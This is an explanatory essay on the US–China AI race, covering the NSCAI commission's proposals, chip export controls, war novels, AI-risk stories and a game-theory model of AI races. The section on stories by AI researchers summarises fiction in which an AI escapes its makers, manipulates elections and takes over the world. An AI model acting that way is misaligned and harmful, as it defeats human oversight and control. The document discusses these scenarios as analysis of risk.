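The commission's proposals fill hundreds of pages, and these are the ones that most concern the contest with China.

| Area | What the commission wanted |
|---|---|
| Research | Double federal spending on non-defence AI research each year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Armed forces | Military AI readiness by 2025 |
| Chip production | Stay at least two generations ahead of China; about $35 billion in federal support and a 40 per cent tax credit |
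| Export controls | Refuse China advanced chip-making tools, together with the Netherlands and Japan |
| White House | A Technology Competitiveness Council led by the vice president |
| People | A Digital Service Academy, a civilian reserve of experts, and green cards for AI PhD graduates of accredited American universities |

The commissioners asked Congress to double funding each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies about $2 billion in 2022 and a sixteenfold rise in four years. Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for AI research a "modest down payment" and foresaw hundreds of billions in federal spending. They compared this spending to President Eisenhower's interstate highways, which cost $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money, and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

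The case for domestic chip plants was more concrete. Most of the world's most advanced chips came from a single plant on Taiwan, 110 miles from China, and a blockade or war could cut off the US supply. The commission also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reported that this goal would make regulators' long-standing practice official policy. A commission official told the newspaper that the main way to protect the lead was to "run faster" than China's chip industry.

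Export controls came second. In 2017 Schmidt had doubted that AI could be kept from others, and thought it had no equivalent of fissile material. His commission partly revised that view. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* agreed that controls on algorithms would probably fail, since anyone could get them, but it identified something closer to fissile material in the machines that make chips. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older argon fluoride immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the silicon, can still produce fairly advanced chips. China bought 29 per cent of the world's imports of chip-making equipment between 2014 and 2018, but none of the largest or most sophisticated manufacturers were Chinese. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse export licences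 for both types of machine by default.

The commission was much more cautious about restricting the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably do substantial damage to the American industry and might leave the country less competitive overall. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only that sellers report sales to China and certify that buyers would not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

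### Restraints on weapons and on decoupling

The commissioners asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also wanted talks with rivals on how AI might make a crisis harder to control. The commissioners worried that two armies' automated systems could respond to each other faster than any commander could step in, escalating a skirmish into a larger conflict that neither government wanted.

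The commission would not support a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. It thought a person could lawfully authorise such weapons if engineers had designed and tested them properly, and it proposed international standards for testing instead. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, it also expected China and Russia to ignore a ban. They might ignore a pledge to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands too, but a government gives up much less by making that pledge, which it has its own reasons to keep, than by renouncing a weapon it expects its enemy to build.

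The commissioners did not want a full break with China. In NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, they accused the Chinese government of a broad campaign of technology theft, but held that the United States could counter it without cutting most research ties. Between 85 and 90 per cent of Chinese students who took PhDs at American universities stayed in the country, so barring them would have deprived the United States of some of its best researchers. The commissioners recommended special checks on visa applicants with links to foreign military and intelligence institutions. They also proposed a regular high-level dialogue with China on emerging technology, partly to find areas for cooperation such as climate change.

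In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had proposed such a commitment more than three years earlier, though nothing shows that its report led to the agreement.

Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told VentureBeat that the commission had acknowledged some of the dangers of AI but should have insisted on civil rights protections before intelligence agencies and the military deployed these systems widely. It was fair to press the commissioners on whether protections would come first, since they had condemned China's use of AI for surveillance and wanted American agencies to adopt AI quickly.

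### Executives advising the government to buy

The objection to the commission's membership is that people who ran or worked for cloud computing companies were advising the government to spend heavily on cloud computing. Chapter 2 of the report, on the foundations of future defence, calls for a common digital infrastructure across the Pentagon. Chapter 11, on innovation, calls for a national research infrastructure that includes cloud resources. The report's urgency came mainly from fear of China, so the members' companies stood to gain if Washington believed in the race.

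Moore and Horvitz abstained from the votes on those two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest, VentureBeat reported. It mentioned no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies sold the same kind of service. In their preface, the commissioners cited five public meetings, more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment, and 2,500 pages released under freedom of information requests as evidence of their openness. Not all of this was voluntary, since the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had sued the commission, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 that the freedom of information law applied to it.

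CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission, and his spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. The rules may have been too weak, even if he followed them.

None of this shows that the commissioners were wrong. Congress wanted people who knew how to build and deploy AI, and in 2018 most of them worked for a handful of companies. Parts of the report also went against those companies' interests, such as a warning that consolidation in the AI industry was stifling competition. But the conflict of interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence for claims that could both raise fear and increase sales, above all the claim that China was about to take the lead.

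### What Congress and the White House did with the proposals

Congress did not follow the commission's recommendation on research funding, though the report shaped the debate three years later. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer was still asking for $32 billion a year and credited the figure to the commission. Biden never created the Technology Competitiveness Council. It is hard to say whether the Pentagon was ready for AI by 2025, because the commission let the Pentagon set the performance goals.

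The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 is the law that most resembles the commission's recommendations. It funded chip plants in the United States and gave their builders a 25 per cent tax credit, though the commission had asked for 40 per cent. In testimony to Congress, Oxman (2026) put China's planned spending on its chip industry at $142 billion, $67 billion more than the total support under the act, which implies a US total of about $75 billion.

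But the act also had other causes. Congress had already authorised the grants, without funding them, in the defence act that became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report. Biden had pledged to support $37 billion for the chip industry the week before the report came out. Senators also knew, independently of the commission, that car factories were short of chips. The commissioners wrote that Congress had adopted a number of their earlier recommendations in the defence act, so their interim reports may have helped at an early stage. The commission seems to have strengthened a campaign that would probably have succeeded without it.

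An online textbook's *Chapter 4*, on high-technology competition, describes the Biden administration's export controls of 7 October 2022. They banned sales to China of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, including foreign products made with American technology, and restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia could no longer sell Chinese customers its A100 and H100 chips, then the standard hardware for training large AI systems.

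On the chips themselves, the administration did close to the opposite of what the commission had recommended, though commentators often treat these rules as its advice put into practice. The commission had wanted certificates and reports to prevent human rights abuses, but the administration imposed a ban based on how powerful the chips were. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had also dropped the commission's best-known target, which was to stay a couple of generations ahead. At a conference held by the commission's successor organisation, he said that this was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

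The administration's policy on chip-making tools was closer to the commission's but did not go as far. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, had been unable to sell them to China since 2019, and Ball (2025) reminded Congress that President Trump had raised the problem of chip-making equipment that same year. The commissioners were therefore endorsing an existing policy on EUV. Their newer idea was to block immersion machines too, where the 2022 rules left a gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and its main customer, Huawei, have been acquiring and repurposing such machines. Oxman cited a phone chip that Huawei released in 2023, made with a process far more advanced than Washington had hoped to allow. In *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP found that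 Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion on chip-making tools in 2024, and called for much wider bans.

The commission recognized that export controls would be difficult because the United States does not make the most important chipmaking machines and needs its allies to refuse to sell them to China too. It urged allies to pass laws that would let them impose their own controls without waiting for an international agreement. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* makes the same point about the years after 2022: the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each control some step of production that Washington cannot block alone.

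### The people who went into government

Members of the commission also took its ideas into government. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021, the month of the final report, with posts at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He worked there on technology and national security while officials were developing their chip policy. He left in the summer of 2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, before officials announced the October controls. Gilman Louie, the founder of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves the intelligence agencies, joined the President's Intelligence Advisory Board in 2022.

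Matheny's career makes it difficult to separate the commission's influence from CSET's. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* makes much the same case as the commission's chapters on chips: China would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain of its own, while the United States and its allies together held an advantage at nearly every step. Saif Khan, who wrote it, later worked at the National Security Council too. Officials could have taken the argument from either report or from Matheny, who worked alongside them. The commission's particular contribution was probably the backing of a bipartisan body with well-known members, which a university research centre could not provide.

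### From "decades away" to a moonshot

The commissioners based their whole case on narrow AI. They knew about the new language models, since they had noted in the January draft that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose writing could almost pass for a person's. They still judged that the breakthroughs needed for AGI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They added that the United States "should not shy away from studying, analyzing, and working to achieve" more human-like systems.

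The passage comes near the end of a chapter explaining the technology, well away from the proposals. The final version, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, kept its heading, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and its opening remark that AI so far had been narrow and deep. The final report also acknowledges that AGI could be dangerous and calls for research on value alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That was unusual in an official American document of the time. But the first-mover advantage the commissioners had in mind did not depend on AGI, and they did not argue that whoever was first would dominate everyone else permanently.

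The commission closed in 2021. Schmidt and much of its staff carried on as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that he chairs. AI Today's friendly account of SCSP's origins (2025) traces the idea to Kissinger, who had led a similar study for the Rockefeller brothers in the 1950s. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024) that many of the team had been following AGI since their early days on the commission. Ylli Bajraktari had been the commission's executive director.

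By January 2025 their advice had come to centre on AGI. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025) urged the government to start "moonshot" programmes, modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI before China. As evidence of China's intentions, it cited two Beijing institutes that openly aim to build AGI, and it argued that national goals and programmes indicate which government is better organised to benefit. The commissioners had used the same argument in 2021, when they called China "organized, resourced, and determined to win". However, an institute's stated aim is weak evidence of what it can build, and China's strongest models came from companies rather than from these two institutes. Two months after the memo, Schmidt co-wrote a paper that argued against an American Manhattan Project for AGI.

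## Fiction and story-form forecasts of war and advanced AI

Penguin Press published *2034: A Novel of the Next World War* on 9 March 2021, eight days after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence submitted its final report, which warned that China might take the lead in AI. In the novel, China has already overtaken the United States in cyber attack capabilities, and American officers find out only when their ships stop working.

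Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, wrote *2034* with James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded a destroyer, a carrier group and finally NATO's forces. *WIRED* devoted its entire February issue to the novel, according to Penguin Random House's *"2034" Novel by Ackerman and Stavridis Launched with WIRED Magazine Takeover*, so technology readers saw it before it reached bookshops.

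### The plot of *2034*

Air Force Times' *Book excerpt* (2021) reprints the opening chapter, which begins on 12 March 2034. Commodore Sarah Hunt is leading three American destroyers past Mischief Reef in the South China Sea, through waters that China claims and the United States regards as international. The navy calls this a freedom of navigation patrol, but Hunt thinks it is "a provocation, plain and simple". Her sailors come across a burning trawler, the *Wen Rui*, find sensitive Chinese communications equipment aboard, and seize the boat. The same day, Major Chris Mitchell, a Marine pilot, is testing a stealth device in an F-35 on the edge of Iranian airspace when someone takes over his plane remotely and lands it in Iran.

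In *2034*, China uses the trawler as bait. It offers to have its ally Iran release Mitchell if the Americans return the boat, and when the talks fail, China attacks. According to Chan's (2021) summary, Hunt loses contact with her other ships just as the Chinese navy engages them, and the deputy national security adviser finds that hackers have broken into his phone and computer. Hunt's flagship sinks. China hides its fleet with stealth materials and false satellite signals, so the Americans cannot target the forces closing in on Taiwan.

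Russia then exploits the crisis by cutting undersea cables. Americans lose internet and power, airports close, and Washington blames Beijing. The United States fires a tactical nuclear weapon at Zhanjiang, a Chinese naval port, and China destroys San Diego and Galveston in response. According to Woodson in *Book Review*, the United States next sends nuclear forces against three Chinese cities. India tries to stop the war by force and sinks the Chinese carrier *Zheng He* with cyber and stealth tools like China's. It acts too late to save Shanghai, where tens of millions die, and emerges from the war as the only great power still functioning.

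Ackerman and Stavridis blame this outcome on misjudgement by both sides. The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2021) lists as the main errors that the Americans underestimate Chinese technology and sail into a simple trap, while the Chinese do not know what would make the United States use nuclear weapons and unintentionally provoke a nuclear strike. Neither president uses the hot line. But Beijing sets the trap on purpose, so the war does not begin by accident. American University's *Book Review of 2034* found that premise far-fetched. The novel is more convincing about how a limited war might grow than about why China would start one.

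The other theme is overconfidence in technology. In the first chapter, Mitchell is bored because his F-35 flies itself. He trusts his father's old watch more than the onboard computer, and he switches off the autopilot because he wants to feel what his great-grandfather felt in the Pacific. Later the Americans recover by tearing the electronics out of their fighters and flying them by hand. Bernstein (2021), in *2034*, thought this ridiculous. Lynch and Morrison (2022), in *The War We Dread*, objected more usefully that a reader could conclude that the best defence against hackers is to use fewer computers, when the obvious answer is better security. They added that the lesson seems to apply only to America, since China's reliance on technology does it little harm.

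China's cyber lead wins it the opening battles and perhaps Taiwan, and then disappears. The Chinese government gambles on this first-mover advantage as if it were permanent, and the lead does China some harm in the end because India turns out to have the same tools.

AI has almost no part in *2034*. Mitchell's autopilot follows a preset flight plan, and the decisive weapon is hacking. The commissioners had worried about automated systems escalating a skirmish, but in the novel people choose each step. Lynch, who had worked for the commission, and Morrison thought that warfare was changing more than the novel shows, because AI alters how fast commanders decide and how they reach decisions. *2034* helped the race narrative more generally by depicting a China that has pulled ahead while Americans assumed they were still in front. In *2054*, the sequel Ackerman and Stavridis published in 2024,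 the rivals compete for advanced AI itself.

### Sabotaged chips in *Ghost Fleet*

Six years before *2034*, the defence analysts P. W. Singer and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet* (2015), in which China and Russia attack American forces in the Pacific and China occupies Hawaii. The Americans' weakness in this novel is their supply chain. A microchip maker owned by the Chinese government supplies parts for the F-35, which becomes in the war what The National Interest's *Imagining World War III* (2015) calls "a trillion-dollar paperweight". According to Motherboard's description of the premise, China makes 70 per cent of the chips in American fighter planes, and the chips contain hidden back doors. The US Navy therefore counterattacks with mothballed warships too old to contain Chinese parts.

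The F-35 is disabled in both novels, but the two weaknesses need different remedies. A government can deal with sabotaged chips, the weakness in Singer and Cole's novel, by making its own or checking the ones it buys. In *Ghost Fleet*, a review for an Air Force journal, Ziarnick praised Singer and Cole for attacking the belief that it does not matter whether America makes computer chips or potato chips. The commission later argued for domestic chip plants too, but mainly because it feared losing access to Taiwan's. Singer and Cole also included more than 20 pages of sources for the technology, so readers can check whether a weapon exists, but the sources cannot show that China would use it as the plot requires.

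The endings differ more. In *Ghost Fleet* the American president rules out nuclear weapons, Silicon Valley's best people join the war effort, and the United States recovers. Lynch and Morrison preferred *2034* because it lacks this comforting turn and shows that the United States can lose.

### What military readers made of the novels

Many reviewers with military or intelligence backgrounds took *2034* seriously as a warning, but several of them did not find its technology believable. Nagl (2021), reviewing the novel for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, wrote that every American officer should read it and called it "sadly plausible". Yet Nagl, a retired Army officer who was teaching at the Army War College, thought it unlikely that a surprise attack could get through American cyber defences so easily. He also noted that the novel, which is about a world war, never mentions the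 US Army or Air Force.

Petersen, who once ran the CIA's office of East Asian analysis, gave the novel the highest rating in *Reviewing 2034* for its clear warning. To show that such a book could be right, he cited *The Great Pacific War*, a 1925 novel in which the British writer Hector Bywater described a surprise Japanese attack on the United States, though in the Panama Canal Zone rather than at Pearl Harbor. Ziarnick had used the same example for *Ghost Fleet*. The argument is weak because people forget the war novels whose predictions failed.

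Woodson, writing in another Air Force journal, was the harshest. He called the Chinese capability "cyber magic", needed to push the plot past what is possible. His better objection was that any American administration since the 1960s would have treated an attack that cut its communications with its nuclear forces as the start of a nuclear first strike, and would have retaliated massively. He also doubted that China would sink a flotilla over a boat, since Soviet pilots had defected with advanced aircraft during the Cold War and nobody had fired a shot over it.

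These objections are more serious than doubts about hacking, because if the cyber attack is impossible, another surprise could replace it in the story. The novel is about miscalculation, but readers can learn little about that subject from it if governments would not escalate in the way Ackerman and Stavridis describe.

Readers still drew policy lessons from *2034*. The Strategist's reviewer thought the scenario made calls for a stronger American military in the region more credible, although a fictional defeat is not evidence that a real one is likely. Lynch and Morrison instead saw a risk that the book could encourage nuclear war. Its nuclear war stops after a few cities are hit, and if enough decision-makers came to believe that such a war could stay limited, they might be more willing to start one.

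Armed forces have continued to commission such stories. In *Useful Fiction*, Singer lists stories written in 2022 and 2023 for the US Marine Corps' special operations command, the US intelligence community and the British defence laboratory DSTL. American University's reviewer quotes his reasoning that people would rather read a gripping story than a white paper. That explains why officers read the stories, but it doesn't show whether the stories change their minds.

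### Does fiction change views of war and weapons?

In *Synthetic Experiences*, the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave (2017) argued that scholars of international relations overrate academic sources and may badly underrate popular culture. They proposed that readers of a novel build a mental picture from the story, a "synthetic experience", which affects their later judgements much as a memory would and can even displace facts they have learned elsewhere.

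Tom Clancy's thrillers were popular in Ronald Reagan's Washington, and Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) reprints some of the evidence of their influence. Senator Dan Quayle cited *Red Storm Rising*, about a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union, as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful. A congressman who wanted money for merchant shipping said the novel probably had more impact than all his charts and graphs. Reagan read the novel to prepare for his 1986 summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, and recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a picture of Soviet intentions.

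The historian Benjamin Griffin, whose dissertation *The Good Guys Win* (2018) is about Reagan's use of fiction, credits Clancy's novel with some of Reagan's confidence in proposing to abolish nuclear weapons. In his account, they looked unnecessary and dangerous because NATO wins the novel's war without them. If Griffin is right, a novel full of admired weapons made a president keener on disarmament, so readers of *2034* or *Ghost Fleet* may not want what their authors wanted.

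*Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019) presents a debate on the article among several critics. David Sylvan raised the most serious objection, that people who already believed in military strength may have picked up Clancy for that reason, so their quoting him does not show that he persuaded them. Valerie Hudson doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of one story among the hundreds a modern reader knows. Kathleen Brennan thought Clancy too easy a case, since everyone knew he was popular with the conservatives then in power. Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had chosen a hard case, because sceptics would least expect fiction to matter at the top of government. Both descriptions of the case are fair. The Clancy episode makes it plausible that a novel can reach a president, but does not show how often this happens or how much it changes.

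Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to measure science fiction's effect on the public in "Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?" (2018). Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and the campaigners' opponents accuse them of borrowing fear from films. Paul Scharre, a prominent writer on these weapons, wondered how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films (quoted in ICDS, 2018).

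Young and Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. They also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed people's answers.

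| What Young and Carpenter tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Calling the weapons "killer robots" | No significant effect |
| Asking about the films first | No significant effect overall |
| Having seen a lot of science fiction | More opposition to autonomous weapons |
| Both heavy viewing and being asked about the films first | Stronger opposition, among the most devoted fans only |

The first two results count against the idea that a scary label or a reminder of a film frightens the public. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. The third result is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people to spend years watching such films, and people who dislike the idea of killing machines may enjoy stories in which the machines are defeated. The fourth is better evidence of an effect, because the researchers deliberately varied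 the order of the questions, but it applies to a small group.

Neither piece of research shows that fiction changed a policy. Quayle already had reasons to want anti-satellite weapons, and Young and Carpenter measured the opinions of ordinary Americans, not those of the officials who negotiate treaties. Young and Carpenter reported high public opposition to autonomous weapons, but three years later the commission still declined to support a ban. They also tested the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, which is very different from an officer reading a 300-page novel about China for a training course.

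### Stories by AI researchers

People who worried about advanced AI also wrote stories, though navies hardly matter in them. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about a group called the Omega team. Its members work inside a technology company, where colleagues consider them dreamers and don't know how close they are to building general AI. Their AI, Prometheus, is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. They start it at nine on a Friday morning and let it redesign itself. By two in the afternoon, its fifth version far exceeds their expectations.

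To raise money for the team, Prometheus first does small paid tasks on Amazon's online marketplace, earning more than two dollars for every dollar of computing the team rents, until it makes a million dollars a day. Next it produces animated films for a media company that the team secretly controls, which takes in over $100 million a day after three months. The team turns down computer games, a bigger market, because Prometheus might use the software to escape onto the internet. Prometheus also writes research reports that unsuspecting engineers turn into better hardware. According to Impett's summary of the ending in *Prometheus Wired*, Prometheus manipulates elections and finally brings about a world state run by the company.

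The Omegas go ahead because they believe that if they do not build the machine first, "someone less idealistic would", and Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. They also fear that unnamed "powerful governments" would shut them down or steal their code. This is arms-race reasoning, but China is not the rival that drives them, and Tegmark names no other opponent. In 2025, Schmidt's successor organisation named China as the rival when it called for programmes to reach AGI first.

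Tegmark's tale also depicts an easily won decisive strategic advantage, in which a lead of one weekend grows into control of the world. This requires the machine to improve itself within hours, on hardware that one company can hide, while nobody outside notices. Even then, according to Impett, Tegmark insisted that Prometheus would sooner or later escape from its makers, the Omegas.

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, complained that authors usually choose a story's ending and then arrange events to reach it. To avoid this, he wrote the most realistic 2022 he could, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. In his story, the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and use a significant share of the world's supply of advanced chips. Chatbots become popular, companies and governments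 use AI for propaganda, and by 2026 assistants can do serious economic work.

China is mostly in the background of *What 2026 looks like*. The United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs, but it barely slows hardware progress. Chinese leaders, pleased with their AI propaganda, think they can safely annex Taiwan sooner than they had expected. By 2026 censorship has split the internet into four territories, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. But no government races to build AGI, and American companies build bigger models because customers and investors pay for them.

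Kokotajlo's scenario differs from Tegmark's tale partly because of hardware. Tegmark's Omegas can win in secret because clever software matters most. Kokotajlo's companies need enormous numbers of chips, which governments can tax, restrict and fight over, and this gives the US–China rivalry a role in the scenario.

Kokotajlo's forecast did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses: Washington restricted chip exports in late 2022, earlier than he expected; AI matched people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted; and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, later worked with Kokotajlo and is a friendly judge, but the claims have dates attached, so anyone can check them.

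Kokotajlo stopped at 2026 because he found 2027 hard to write, and he never finished his draft of that year. He explained in a later note that AI takes over in the draft, and that many readers had found the published part reasonable without seeing where it was heading. *AI 2027*, which he later wrote with four co-authors, moved the contest with China from the background to the centre of the plot.

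## The governance researchers' case that racing itself is the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled mathematically how many precautions rival AI teams would drop in order to finish first, and what would make them drop more. They did not ask who would win, and they mentioned neither the United States nor China. The journal *AI & Society* published the model in 2016. The Omega team in Max Tegmark's story, published four years after the 2013 paper, has the same fear of being beaten to AI.

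Armstrong and colleagues feared that the winner of an AI race might build an unsafe system, whereas the US commission later feared that America would lose. Many AI researchers came to share the worry about safety. In 2017 researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and agreed on a set of principles for AI. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses the "Race Avoidance" principle, which asks teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards.

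### How the 2013 model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

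The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest. When µ is 10, dropping them hardly helps.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as the AI works, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

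Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

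Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and letting a rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs the team ε/n. Nobody wants to change when the gain equals the cost:

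se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

This holds while µ is below en. Above that point, recklessness gains so little that every team takes full precautions.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risks. In equilibrium, a team's level of safety is s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is how much each team minds losing to a rival. The overall risk of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ, the maximum possible capability, is below en − e + 1.

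If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must set its own safety more than Δ lower, so its AI would work with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it gives up instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e, again up to a limit of 1, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to compete. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two randomly chosen capabilities are a third apart on average, so the leader's AI works only a third of the time.

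The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity has the most consistent effect, since reducing it never raises the risk. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk altogether. Armstrong and colleagues summed this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

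Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by being reckless. But extra teams lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to just over 1 per cent with five.

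The result about information surprised the three researchers. Ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the other numbers. At e = 0.5 public knowledge is safer, but when µ rises to 2 and two teams are at full enmity, the risk is 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public. This suggests that hostile rivals should sometimes keep their abilities secret. The researchers admitted that secrecy could also make it harder to build the trust they recommended.

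The model is useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows what µ is for AI. At µ = 2, two bitterly hostile teams that know nothing about their abilities take every precaution.

### What the model takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single prize for whoever builds the first powerful AI. That assumption fits a race to AGI if the first AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, but it is a poor fit for the commercial contest Kai-Fu Lee described.

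They also assumed that safety precautions slow a team down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so every precaution lowers it. The model therefore shows how much safety rational teams would give up if they faced this trade-off, not whether they face it. Teams in some fields may not, because customers avoid products that fail, much as the US commission expected soldiers to avoid systems that fail.

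Each team in the model also chooses only once, so it can't respond to what its rivals do. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts raised this objection in 2019 in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, and added that the model leaves out rewards and punishments that might keep teams careful. Most later work changes one or more of these assumptions.

### Dafoe's agenda

The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote *AI Governance* (2018) for researchers who wanted to help the world prepare for advanced AI, and concentrated on extreme risks. He cited a survey in which the typical AI expert saw about a 10 per cent chance that machines would be better than people at every task within a decade, and about a 25 per cent chance within two. Dafoe thought even those odds justified starting work.

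Dafoe asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. These fields might include cyber operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis, or AI research. Nobody would yet know which abilities would arrive first or how to make them safe. He wanted researchers to work out beforehand what they would tell that laboratory and governments.

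His four sources of catastrophe were:

- Lasting totalitarianism, as rulers use AI to watch and manipulate people.
- War between great powers, which one of them might start to prevent a shift in power, or which might begin by accident because AI makes a crisis move too fast.
- Superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values.
- A gradual loss of values, as each competitor keeps giving up what it cares about to stay in the contest.

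Racing can make all but the first of these more likely. Preventive war is an especially awkward danger for anyone who wants to win the race, because it can happen even if the technology works as intended. If a government believes that its rival's AI will soon work perfectly and give the rival control over that government, it has a reason to attack early.

Dafoe defined a technology race by its "large gains from relative advantage". Competitors who expect such gains have strong reasons to sacrifice safety, transparency, accountability and democracy. In a 2017 talk, he presented a plausible conjecture about why time matters so much. It holds that checking whether an AI system has the right goals is not very hard if its makers can test it thoroughly before release, as drug companies test medicines, but almost impossible if they can't. A race takes away the time they need for testing.

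He was similarly tentative in the agenda. Its part on race dynamics is less than two pages long and contains 18 questions, including what kinds of race are most dangerous, whether a leader can keep its lead by closing off its research, and whether politicians already think in terms of a race. Readers are wrong to cite the agenda as having shown that an AI race would be disastrous, because it only lists questions to research.

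Dafoe asked whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He called this "plausible and important", but pointed to an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. If close races are more dangerous, the leader should try to stay well ahead, and Dafoe wrote that it would then arguably be better for leaders to stop their capabilities from spreading. Someone worried about safety could therefore support the same export controls as someone who wants to beat China.

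### His conditions for avoiding a race

Dafoe listed six conditions that he thought would make international cooperation on advanced AI more likely, and judged AI against them.

| Condition | Dafoe's view of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Could be favourable, if they come to see racing as a threat to human survival |
| They already trust each other | Fairly favourable, compared with earlier arms races |
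| They agree on what compliance means | Less favourable than in other fields |
| Anyone can check compliance quickly | Less favourable, though technical work might help |
| Being cheated would do little harm | Less favourable, though technical work might help |
| There is little to gain from cheating | Less favourable than in other fields |

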